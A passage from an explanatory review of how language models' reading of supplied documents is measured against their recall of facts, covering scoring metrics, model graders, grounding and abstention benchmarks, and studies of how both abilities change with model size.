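|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
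| Long, correct | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Long, wrong | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

All three replies score zero on exact match. The long correct reply has the highest recall, but the other two tie because leaving out "on" lowers recall as much as leaving out "Greenfield". The reply that names the wrong university scores higher than the long correct reply on both F1 and precision. Even a denial, "There was no ransomware attack on Greenfield University", would get a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.77.

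Long replies have the same effect on whole datasets. When Monteiro and colleagues supplied the invented articles, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had almost the same token recall, 59.0% and 60.9%, but their F1 scores were 33.3% and 61.9% because GPT-3.5 Turbo added far more words. A ranking of models can therefore change with the measure. Without the article, GPT-3.5 Turbo's reply to the banshee question was four sentences long and included a remark that its knowledge of omens was "lacking". It still got full recall because the reference answer is the single word "Death", which the reply contained.

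BERTScore is designed to give credit for synonyms by comparing numerical representations of words instead of their spelling. On the same dataset, GPT-4o had a BERTScore of 92.7 with the articles. Without them, its BERTScore was still 84.0, although its token recall was only 8.6%. A model can therefore have a BERTScore in the eighties while getting almost nothing right.

### Language models as graders

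A second language model can mark the replies instead, using the question and the reference answer. A competent grader should accept both correct Greenfield replies and reject the one about Lakeside. Cheng and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each reply to their closed-book questions as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. "Unknown" means that the grader can't confidently match the reply with the reference. They average three grades per reply. A mixed panel of models from three companies produced the same ranking, which is reassuring, though models can share mistakes.

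A better check is to have people label a sample of replies and compare the grader's verdicts with theirs. The rate of agreement can be misleading when most replies are good. If 87 of 100 replies are good, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 87% of the time but catches none of the bad replies. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying good replies and for identifying bad ones. The grader that accepts everything gets 0.93 on the good replies and 0 on the bad ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

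In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose their graders by testing seven prompts on each of three models, using roughly 400 replies with an 87 to 13 mix of good and bad. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With one prompt, GPT-4o accepted 98% of the replies that people had rejected. With another, which included a double-check, it accepted only 18% of them but also rejected 39% of the good replies. With the prompt they chose for it, GPT-4o accepted 32% of the bad replies and rejected 17% of the good ones.

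They also found that models generally rated their own replies higher than other models' replies, by 3.23% on average. Using graders from several companies reduces this bias, but doesn't remove it if only some of the tested models come from the same company as a grader.

### Correct answers and supported answers

Comparing a reply with a reference answer tests whether the reply is correct, but whether the document supports it has to be judged separately. A model that answers *The Guns of Navarone* when given the page that never mentions the Dodecanese Campaign is correct, even though the page doesn't support its answer. The altered chemistry text does support the answer "white frost", which is false. For an invented article, a correct answer is usually also a supported one, because a model has little chance of reaching the reference answer except through the text.

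Jacovi and colleagues built FACTS Grounding to test whether the document supports a reply. It has 1,719 prompts, half of them private. Each combines a document from the web, an instruction to use only that document, and a request that calls for a long reply. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can reach 32,000. One covers how American courts interpret a law on medical marijuana prosecutions, and the request is "What did the first circuit conclude?"

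The graders first decide whether the reply does what the user asked. Without this step, a model could score well by being vague. For example, if a user asked why revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3", which is supported but useless. The graders then check the reply's claims against the document and fail the whole reply if any claim is unsupported. A model's score is the percentage of its replies that pass both steps, averaged over the graders.

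Long replies are more likely to fail under this all-or-nothing rule. Suppose each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A reply with five claims then passes 90% of the time, and one with 30 claims passes only 55% of the time.

FACTS Grounding also can't separate reading from recall, because models may have trained on its documents. Jacovi and colleagues fairly reply that the requests are new and that the instructions forbid outside knowledge. But graders judge only the finished response, so a fact recalled from training passes if it also appears in the document.

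In January 2025 the top score was 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In December 2025 Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the graders, and the top score was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that models became worse. Cheng and colleagues compared the old and new graders on 320 replies that people had already labelled. The counts in this table follow from their published precision and recall figures.

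| Grader | Good replies rejected (of 252) | Bad replies accepted (of 68) | Total accepted (of 320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 3 | 58 | 307 |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 29 | 48 | 271 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 54 | 49 | 247 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 42 | 35 | 245 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 69 | 22 | 205 |

The three old graders accepted 86% of these replies on average and the two new ones accepted 70%, while people accepted 79%. Changing the graders lowered the score by 16 points on the same replies. The new pair rejects more of the bad replies, but GPT-5 also rejects more than a quarter of the good ones.

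The December results also show how far support and recall can diverge. The table gives scores in percent for five of the 15 models.

| Model | FACTS Grounding | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

OpenAI's o3 answered almost twice as many closed-book questions as Claude Opus 4.5, but far fewer of its replies stayed within the document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on recall but 5 points lower on grounding.

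Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, holds the private prompts and runs the tests, according to Google DeepMind. The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's board in March 2026 with 76.17%. That may be closer to the maximum than it looks, because a model whose replies were all good would score only about 78% if the new graders made errors at the same rates on every model's replies. But under the same assumption, a model whose replies were all bad would score 42%, and o3 scored below that. The error rates therefore evidently vary, and the 78% is a rough guess.

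Scores that other developers publish may not be comparable with Kaggle's. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a model report from August, uses FACTS Grounding with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as graders.

### Questions the document does not answer

In 2018 Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which programs also had to abstain on unanswerable questions. Basmov and colleagues modelled their tests on it, and chose their prompts by trying them on 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions. In one of their examples, the text is "If John was tall, he would have been a basketball player", and the question is "Who is tall?" A program that matches words will answer John, but the text doesn't name anyone who is tall.

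A fifth of RepLiQA's questions cannot be answered from the article, including nearly 3,800 in the first split. Monteiro and colleagues put these 3,800 to several models, once with the article and once without it, and told them to abstain if they had no useful information. A perfect model would have abstained every time. All the models abstained more often with the article than without it.

A model given an article on the right subject can check that the fact is missing, but a model given only the question has no indication that the people and events in it are invented. The prompts may also have encouraged guessing by telling the model that it was an all-knowing genius.

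The test contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that replied "UNANSWERABLE" every time would score 100%. A high abstention rate therefore isn't enough to show good judgement. The experimenter also needs to know how often the model abstains when the document does contain the answer.

### What abstention does to a reading score

Suppose a test has 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. Model A can find 72 of the 80 answers, but it is overcautious and abstains on 16 of those questions, as well as on the 8 it can't answer. Model B can find only 56 answers. It never abstains, and 6 of its 24 guesses on the remaining answerable questions happen to be right.

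| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers it can find (of 80) | 72 | 56 |
| Right answers it gives (of 80) | 56 | 62 |
| Score on answerable questions | 70% | 77.5% |
| Correct abstentions (of 20) | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong answers in the whole test | 0 | 38 |

On answerable questions, Model A can find 90% of the answers but scores 70%, while Model B can find 70% and scores 77.5%, so a test with only these questions would rank the weaker reader first. Including unanswerable questions reverses the order, with 76 correct replies for A and 62 for B, and shows that B tends to answer even when the document does not contain the answer.

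The closed-book results by Cheng and colleagues include a real example of this. o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%, but o3 declined only 1.9% while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Although o3 has the higher plain accuracy, anyone who has to act on the answers would probably prefer GPT-5.

A single number cannot describe both how well a model reads and how cautious it is, so it is more useful to report three rates: right answers on answerable questions, abstentions on answerable questions, and abstentions on unanswerable ones. If the model often abstains on answerable questions, the experimenter can repeat the questions with an instruction to give a best guess. Model A would then give the 16 answers it found but withheld, and perhaps make a few lucky guesses.

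### Does the passage settle the question?

Some questions are unanswerable by accident. For about a fifth of TriviaQA's Wikipedia questions, the documents lack the necessary information. Oracle passages had the same fault in one study of small models. Joren and colleagues call a passage that settles its question "sufficient context". A person or a model can check for sufficient context from the question and passage alone, before anyone scores a reply.

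Checking whether each passage is sufficient to answer its question can change what a score means. Suppose two models each give the reference answer to 70 of 100 questions, and the check finds that only 80 of the passages are sufficient. The first model got 60 of its right answers on those 80 questions and 10 on the other 20. Those 10 must have involved memory or luck, so its reading score is at most 60/80, or 75%. The second model got all 70 on questions with sufficient passages, so its reading score is at most 70/80, or 87.5%.

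A model's correct answer doesn't show that the passage contains enough information, because the model may already know the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore check the evidence as well as the models' answers. Their procedure links each part of a reference answer to particular facts and passages in the source, then checks that these support it. If a question combines several facts, the selected passages must be enough to answer it, and at least two of them must contain necessary information. Two human experts then reviewed each item, and a third joined the discussion of the groups of questions on which they initially disagreed, about 5% of the total.

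Disagreements about whether a passage is sufficient are hard to avoid, because understanding any passage takes some background knowledge. One of the FACTS Grounding prompts bars the grader from using world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". For the Eurythmics question, most people would probably consider it trivial to know that Annie is a woman's name, but a strict checker could reasonably mark the passage insufficient.

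## How do recall and reading change as models get larger?

Closed-book scores rise with model size across the whole range tested, from about a hundred million weights to more than a trillion. The ability to answer from a short passage rises steeply up to a few billion weights and slowly after that. The evidence on reading is weaker than the evidence on recall, partly because several of the studies supplied documents that the models could have learned from in training.

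### Removing weights

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) made models smaller to see which ability declined first. Their main method was pruning, which sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. They pruned one layer at a time, choosing which weights to remove and adjusting the others so that the layer's output on sample text changed as little as possible. They did not train the models further after pruning. Pruning a 30B model by 60% leaves about 12 billion nonzero weights.

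They pruned four Meta models that are now long out of date: OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B. The closed-book questions came from TriviaQA and from WebQuestions, whose answers are in a public database. The open-book questions came from Natural Questions, the 881 TriviaQA questions whose documents fit in the models' context, and DisentQA, in which the document contradicts the real answer. The table shows how much they could prune before the models' average exact-match score fell by more than 5% of its original value, for example from 60% to below 57%.

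| Task | Dataset | Weights they could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Evidence supplied | TriviaQA | 50% |
| Evidence supplied | Natural Questions | 60% |
| Contradicting document | DisentQA | 70% |

Jin and colleagues consider contradicting documents the most rigorous of these tests of context use. But pruning may raise scores on this test by weakening the model's memory of facts that conflict with the document. OPT-30B's score on DisentQA rose by 9.7% at one level of pruning. The 70% figure may therefore overstate how well the ability to read survived pruning.

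Pruning damages a model that was trained at full size, so its effect might differ from that of training a smaller one. Jin and colleagues therefore compared OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. Scores on both closed-book datasets fell by more than 5% from the 30B model to the 13B model. With the evidence supplied, even the 6.7B model stayed within 5% of the 30B model.

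Their other experiments showed a smaller gap in the same direction. With a simpler pruning method, they could remove up to 30% of the weights for closed-book TriviaQA and 40% with the documents. For two versions of another model, Pythia-12B, the limits were 20% closed-book and 30% with the documents. They reported these limits in steps of 10%, so the two tasks were only one step apart.

The 5% rule also makes the open-book scores look slightly more robust. If a model scores 40% closed-book and 80% open-book, it can lose 2 points closed-book but 4 points open-book before the loss counts.

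### Room for facts

Jin and colleagues conjectured that the number of weights a model needs for storing facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while a smaller set of weights may be enough to process whatever is in the context. The same would apply to looking up an answer. A model doesn't need to store the attack on Greenfield University in its weights if the article is in the context, and the steps for finding a date and copying out what happened are the same for any article.

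Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how much information models store by training them from scratch on made-up biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because a program had picked these facts at random, the researchers could calculate how much information a model had stored. They measured it in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so picking one of 200 birth cities takes about 7.6 bits.

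A biography has 2 possible pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. The place of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. Leaving out the name, the total is

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits,

which is also the figure in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), a later study that used the same kind of biographies.

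Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a 1B model can store 2 billion bits, or about 42 million of these biographies, and an 8B model can store eight times as many. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the rate fell to about 1 bit per weight.

Other estimates of the rate differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per weight on random data, using small models, the smallest of which could hold only about 5,000 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.6 bits per weight for models built like GPT. In each case, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found the same straight-line relation with real facts from Wikidata, a public database.

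Models trained on the web probably store far less than 2 bits of useful facts per weight. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts junk text, the models' capacity for the biographies fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Unused capacity might explain how the models in the pruning study kept nearly all of their closed-book score after losing 30% of their weights, since a model already storing as many facts as it could would have lost some.

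The two studies' findings seem to conflict on where a model stores its facts. Jin and colleagues separately pruned LLaMA-13B's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights hurt closed-book TriviaQA performance more than removing 60% of the attention weights. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with no feed-forward layers still stored nearly 2 bits per weight after enough training. Pruning shows where a particular model stored its facts, and a model built differently can apparently store them elsewhere.

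The biography experiments don't test the other half of the conjecture, that looking up an answer needs only a fixed amount of capacity. To test this, we need reading scores from models of different sizes.

### Why closed-book scores rise slowly

A model with ten times the weights can store about ten times as many facts, but its closed-book score doesn't rise tenfold. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, up to 1,400 factual questions ranging from easy to very obscure. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

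We'd expect this if some facts are far more common in training text than others. A small model learns the common facts, and a larger model uses its extra capacity to learn rarer ones. Scores on a test that ranges evenly from common to rare facts will then rise by a similar number of points each time model size is multiplied by ten.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found this pattern when they asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of about 2,400 citations, compared with about 800 for the 405B version, so the larger model recalled less famous work. The smallest of the three, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

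The 16-point figure should be treated with some caution because the way Li selected questions makes a smooth rise with model size more likely. Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

A second result from the same test is less affected by this problem. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled no more facts than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Li contrasts this with skills such as reasoning, where small models have improved quickly. If reading is more like those skills, better training should let smaller models read well without helping them store many more facts.

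### Two abilities in 23 models

Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, measured recall and reading in 23 models from 135M to 32B parameters. They measured recall with closed-book TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They measured reading, which they called external factual knowledge, with five tests that supply some text. Recall differed by 39.5% between the larger and smaller halves of the models, while scores with supplied text differed by only 8.5%.

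The second figure probably understates how much size helped. One of the five tests, MultiRC, has questions that draw on several sentences of a short paragraph. Qwen2.5's score on it fell from 40% at 0.5B to 14% at 32B, while its scores on the other four rose. A problem with the prompt or the marking seems more likely than the larger model being so much worse at reading paragraphs. Excluding MultiRC increases the average gain between those two sizes from 11 points to 20, close to the 23-point rise in recall.

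Not all of the remaining tests measure reading either. In COPA, the model gets a one-sentence premise and chooses the more plausible of two continuations, so there is no passage to look anything up in. Another test uses CNN and Daily Mail articles that the models may have trained on. Collado-Montañez and colleagues show clearly that recall grows with size, but their results on supplied text are much weaker evidence of how reading changes.

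### Fresh news from 0.5B to 72B

OKBench, the test made from a single day's news, is better suited to the question because most of its facts were new to the models. Li and colleagues gave it to models of many sizes, with and without the article each question came from. They used an open-ended version, which required a short answer copied from the article, and a multiple-choice version with four options. The table gives scores in percent for three families of models, from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and the earlier correction r, the share of previously unknown answers that a model got from the article.

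| Model | Open-ended, no article | Open-ended, with article | Open-ended, r | Four options, no article | Four options, with article | Four options, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6 | 70.1 | 0.69 | 31.1 | 59.1 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.5 | 86.1 | 0.84 | 44.2 | 94.1 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.2 | 89.8 | 0.88 | 53.3 | 95.8 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.2 | 89.8 | 0.88 | 54.0 | 96.2 | 0.92 |
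| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.8 | 74.7 | 0.74 | 26.6 | 55.1 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2 | 86.6 | 0.86 | 42.9 | 91.6 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7 | 82.9 | 0.82 | 30.9 | 94.8 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.1 | 90.1 | 0.88 | 57.2 | 95.7 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.5 | 70.9 | 0.70 | 28.2 | 55.2 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.0 | 85.5 | 0.84 | 41.7 | 90.6 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 | 89.6 | 0.89 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 0.90 |
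| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 90.9 | 0.89 | 56.3 | 96.5 | 0.92 |

For Gemma 3 1B on the open-ended questions, for example, r is (0.701 − 0.046) / (1 − 0.046), or 0.69. It rises to 0.84 at 4B but only to 0.88 at 27B. The score without the article rises throughout the range and is almost four times as high at 27B as at 1B. The correction changes the open-ended scores little because few of the answers were known or guessable. It changes scores more on the four-option questions, where the largest models could answer over half without the article.

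Li and colleagues say reading levels off at about 3B to 4B parameters, though Qwen2.5 is already close to that level at 1.5B. Part of the levelling comes from the test itself. An open-ended answer had to match the article's wording apart from capitals and punctuation, and the best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 92.4%, so a model at 90% has little left to gain. The questions are also easy for anyone who has the article, since each asks for a few words from one news story. Once a model can answer them reliably, the test can't measure whether a larger one reads better.

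The improvement with size looks larger in error rates than in scores. When Gemma had the article, its error rate fell from 13.9% at 4B to 10.2% at 27B on open-ended questions, and from 5.9% to 3.8% on questions with four options. The larger model made about a quarter to a third fewer mistakes, which could matter to someone who asks thousands of questions.

Models at 1B and below did better without the four options, finding and copying the answer to 70 to 75% of the open-ended questions. Most of their trouble with the four-option questions seems to have been in choosing among the options, though Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to an inability to process the passage well enough to find the answer. The steep rise in four-option scores between 1B and 4B therefore isn't all due to better reading.

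Scores also don't always rise with size. On open-ended questions with the article supplied, Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the 3B Llama model, and Qwen2.5 14B, at 84.7%, did worse than the 1.5B Qwen model. With 2,350 questions, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points. The gap between the two Llama models is larger than that, so it probably comes from differences in training or in how the models word their answers.

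On questions about recent events, supplying the text helped far more than using a larger model. Gemma 3 4B scored 90.7% on the four-option questions when a simple keyword search supplied three articles from that day, while Gemma 3 27B scored 54.0% with no articles.

### Models with public training data

Researchers usually have to guess what a model's training data contained. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could check, because they tested nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of 97 million educational web pages. They took questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD and searched the collection for documents containing the answer. A language model then checked whether the text around the answer answered the question. For example, one question asks whom Justin Bieber's song "Love Yourself" is about, and the reference answer is "Rihanna". The search found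 her name in a sentence about Icelandic musicians, but this match didn't count because the sentence didn't answer the question.

By this procedure, the training data contained the answers to 66% of the Natural Questions set and 71% of the SQuAD set. The next table covers only these "supported" questions and gives the range of scores, in percent, for the tested versions of each model size. A language model marked the answers. The Natural Questions passages are extracts from the training data, and the SQuAD passages are the ones the questions were written about.

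| Size | Versions tested | Natural Questions, closed-book | Natural Questions, with passage | SQuAD, closed-book | SQuAD, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561M | 3 | 0.5–1.4 | 1.6–2.3 | 0.2–1.1 | 4.0–8.1 |
| 1.9B | 2 | 22.4–22.6 | 47.6–49.2 | 16.9–17.3 | 73.6–74.0 |
| 2.2B | 3 | 27.1–28.3 | 52.2–52.8 | 21.0–22.8 | 74.9–77.9 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more from a passage, because adding one multiplied scores on Natural Questions by 2.4 on average for the 561M models and by only 1.9 for the 2.2B models. But the 561M models scored about 1% without a passage and gained only one point with it, so they could hardly answer anything either way.

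Nearly all of the improvement on Natural Questions between the 1.9B and 2.2B model sizes came from recall. Scores with the passage rose by 3 to 5 points, but r barely changed, at 0.32 to 0.34 for the smaller size and 0.34 for the larger. On SQuAD, r was 0.68 to 0.69 for the smaller size and 0.68 to 0.71 for the larger. The two sizes are close, so these results are weak evidence of how a much larger model would perform.

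Recall also depended on how often the answer appeared in training. For the two larger model sizes, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for those found in one to five. Frequency still helped when a passage was supplied, but less.

### Does having seen the answer help a model read?

Gu and colleagues also compared SQuAD questions whose answers they had found in the training data with questions whose answers they hadn't, giving the model the original passage each time. The 1.9B and 2.2B models scored 4 to 6 points higher on the first group. They take this to mean that knowledge in the weights adds to what the passage provides.

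This could happen without the models reading familiar material any better. The main 1.9B model answered 17.3% of the supported questions closed-book and 73.6% with the passage, so r is (0.736 − 0.173) / (1 − 0.173), or 0.68. It answered 1.5% of the unsupported questions closed-book and 68.8% with the passage, so r is again 0.68. By this estimate, recall accounts for the whole difference between the two scores with the passage. The estimate is rough because an exact-match program graded the answers for the 1.5% score, while a language model graded the others, but a somewhat higher closed-book score would barely change it.

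When the exact-match program marks all the replies, r still differs between supported questions (0.63) and unsupported ones (0.55). This may be due to how the questions were sorted. A long or awkwardly worded answer is less likely to appear word for word in the training data, so its question is more likely to count as unsupported. A model is also less likely to reproduce such an answer exactly, even if it has understood the passage.

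### Differences in training

The nanochat models differ in training text as well as size. The base model for the 2.2B *nanochat-d34-finetuned* trained on 88.7 billion tokens, or 40 per weight, according to its model card. That is twice the usual ratio, as ulanch notes in *nanochat-d34-GGUF*, a page offering the model in another file format. At the usual ratio of 20, a 561M model would train on about 11 billion tokens. The larger model therefore has about four times as many weights but trained on about eight times as much text, so some of its advantage in both recall and reading may come from the extra training.

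The last stage of training teaches a model to answer questions instead of just continuing text, and different people also carried it out for different versions. Gu and colleagues tested several versions of each size to guard against differences in this training. But two of the three 2.2B versions have identical exact-match scores on every test, so they may be the same model under two names.

Training probably explains much of the failure at 561M. Qwen2.5 0.5B is slightly smaller, yet it answered 71% of the open-ended OKBench questions when given the article. The questions and marking were different, but a model of that size can evidently learn to find a short answer in a news story.

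## Why do some studies find that size does not help, or that small models cannot read?

On questions about one day's news, models with about 4B parameters answered from the article almost as well as models with 70B. Other studies seem to contradict this. Monteiro and colleagues saw no clear gain from size on their invented articles, and in some families the smaller model did better. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) found that models of up to 7B missed most answers they didn't already know, even when the passage was supposed to contain the evidence. The studies chose their passages and marked their answers in very different ways, which explains much of the disagreement.

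### Recall and F1 on the invented articles

Monteiro and colleagues named three cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one: GPT-3.5 against GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku against Claude 3 Sonnet, and Cohere's Command R against Command R+. They based this only on token recall on the answerable questions. Their full results also include F1, and the table shows both measures, in percent, for seven pairs of related models.

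| Smaller and larger model | Recall, smaller | Recall, larger | F1, smaller | F1, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | 59.0 | 60.9 | 33.3 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.8 | 66.5 | 46.9 | 55.4 |
| Command R, Command R+ | 50.2 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | 54.8 | 56.4 | 50.5 | 55.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B | 63.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 46.3 |
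| Mistral Small, Mistral Large | 64.4 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 46.3 |
| WizardLM 2 7B, WizardLM 2 8x22B | 65.8 | 63.6 | 24.5 | 47.2 |

Only one of the three reported reversals, Command R's, appears here, and only in recall. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet score slightly higher than the smaller models in their families on recall and much higher on F1. The larger model has higher recall in five of the seven pairs and higher F1 in six.

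The table probably disagrees with the reported reversals because it covers different questions. It seems to include the fifth of the questions that are unanswerable, and if so, every correct abstention earns full marks on both measures. GPT-4o could then score higher than GPT-3.5 by abstaining correctly more often, while still giving slightly fewer of the reference answer's words on answerable questions.

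A model that gives fewer words from the reference answer has not necessarily read the document less well. The prompt asked for the shortest possible answer, but many of the reference answers are full sentences. The one about Dr. Moreno and lack of sleep has 19 words after tidying. The reply "A higher risk of depression and anxiety" is correct but contains only 5 of them, so its recall is 0.26. A model that follows the instruction well can therefore score lower on recall than one that rambles.

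F1 is also an imperfect measure of reading. The same reply about Dr. Moreno scores only 0.40. Mistral Large has the highest recall of all 18 models tested but a lower F1 than Mistral Small because, like GPT-3.5, it added extra words.

Monteiro and colleagues also had the models pick each article's topic from a list of 17, a task in which wording hardly matters. They report results for both models in six of the seven pairs (all but Claude), and the larger model did better in all six. Llama 3's F1 rose from 49.9% at 8B to 67.8% at 70B. But picking a topic takes only the gist of an article, so these results don't show which model is better at finding a particular fact.

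Monteiro and colleagues guessed many of the models' sizes. Where a company hadn't published a size, they went by the model's name or price. For example, they counted GPT-4o as larger than GPT-3.5 because it cost more. Google's models are hard to rank by size. Gemini Flash 1.5 beat Gemini Pro on both measures, but it seems to belong to a newer generation, so its lead may have nothing to do with size.

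Llama 3 is a better comparison because both sizes come from Meta and belong to the same generation. Its recall rose by 1.6 points and its F1 by 4.8 as the size increased almost ninefold. This fits the news results quite well, because the smallest models given the invented articles had 7B parameters, and scores on the news questions had already levelled off at that size.

### Oracle passages chosen by matching words

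Pandey's result is harder to reconcile with the news test. Pandey gave 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, to SmolLM2 at 360M and Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. Each model first answered without a passage, and the questions it got right by exact match counted as known to it. The models then answered with passages from a search program, and again with an oracle passage at the top of the list. The table gives exact match in percent for the 756 questions that had an oracle passage.

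| Model | Share of questions known | Unknown, search | Unknown, oracle | Known, search | Known, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5 | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

With the oracle passage, the models missed 85 to 100% of the unknown answers. The three Qwen models also lost 42 to 57% of the answers they had given correctly without it. The 360M model lost all of its known answers, but it had only 11. Pandey concludes that small models fail mainly at using passages, and that better search would help them little.

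This conclusion assumes that the oracle passages contained the evidence, and many of them may not have. Pandey took the passages from about 2% of English Wikipedia, sampled by article title and cut into 100-word pieces, so the article a question was about would usually be missing. A passage qualified as an oracle if it contained the words of the answer. Other articles sometimes state the same fact, but an answer such as "Denmark" or "1889" also appears in many passages about something else.

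Gu and colleagues found the same problem in nanochat's training data. For example, Rihanna's name appeared in a sentence about Icelandic musicians. Rejecting such matches reduced the share of Natural Questions with an answer in the data from 73.9% to 66.2%, so about one in ten of the matched questions had only coincidental matches.

We can't apply that rate to Pandey's passages. Gu and colleagues looked at up to 100 documents per question from a collection of 97 million, so they had many chances to find a genuine match. Pandey chose one passage per question from a much smaller collection, where the rate of coincidences could be far higher.

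Pandey's own search results also suggest that many oracle passages did not plainly answer their questions. The better of the two basic search programs compared passages with the question by meaning. Its top 20 results included a passage with the answer's words for 38.2% of the Natural Questions and 30.6% of the HotpotQA questions, or 344 questions in all. So the oracle passage was missing from the top 20 for at least 412 of the 756 questions, though a passage that plainly answers a question would usually rank that high. Some of the missing passages may still have contained the evidence, since search programs can miss relevant passages, especially for two-step questions.

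Suppose, for illustration, that only a fifth of the oracle passages gave enough information to answer their questions. A model that answered 70% of those questions correctly and none of the others would score 14%, close to the 7B model's result. If all the passages gave enough information, the same score would mean the model could hardly read. Pandey reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages changed the results by at most one point, but more than 15% could still be inadequate. Pandey also acknowledges that some matches may be incidental.

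If the passages were often irrelevant, some of the errors may not be failures to read. About 24% of the 7B model's failures were refusals. In one example, the 3B model was asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* and replied that it couldn't tell from the context. Pandey counts this as a failure because the passage contained Andrew Lloyd Webber's name, but the refusal was correct if the passage named him without saying he wrote the music. Another 61% of the 7B model's failures had no meaningful overlap with the passage, which Pandey takes as a sign that the model ignored it. A model would produce the same pattern if the passage was irrelevant and it tried to answer from memory.

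The models may also have lost some answers they knew because the prompt told them to answer from the context, even when the passages were irrelevant. But when Pandey allowed the 3B model to fall back on its own knowledge, its score with passages found by search rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%, still below the 19.5% it scored without any passages. The passages evidently distracted the model as well. Gu and colleagues likewise found that irrelevant documents lowered nanochat's accuracy.

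Exact-match scoring lowered the scores somewhat. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3B model answered that construction ran between 1887 and 1889, and got no credit because the reference answer was just "1889". Accepting wordy and partial matches would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%, so strict marking explains only a small part of the failure.

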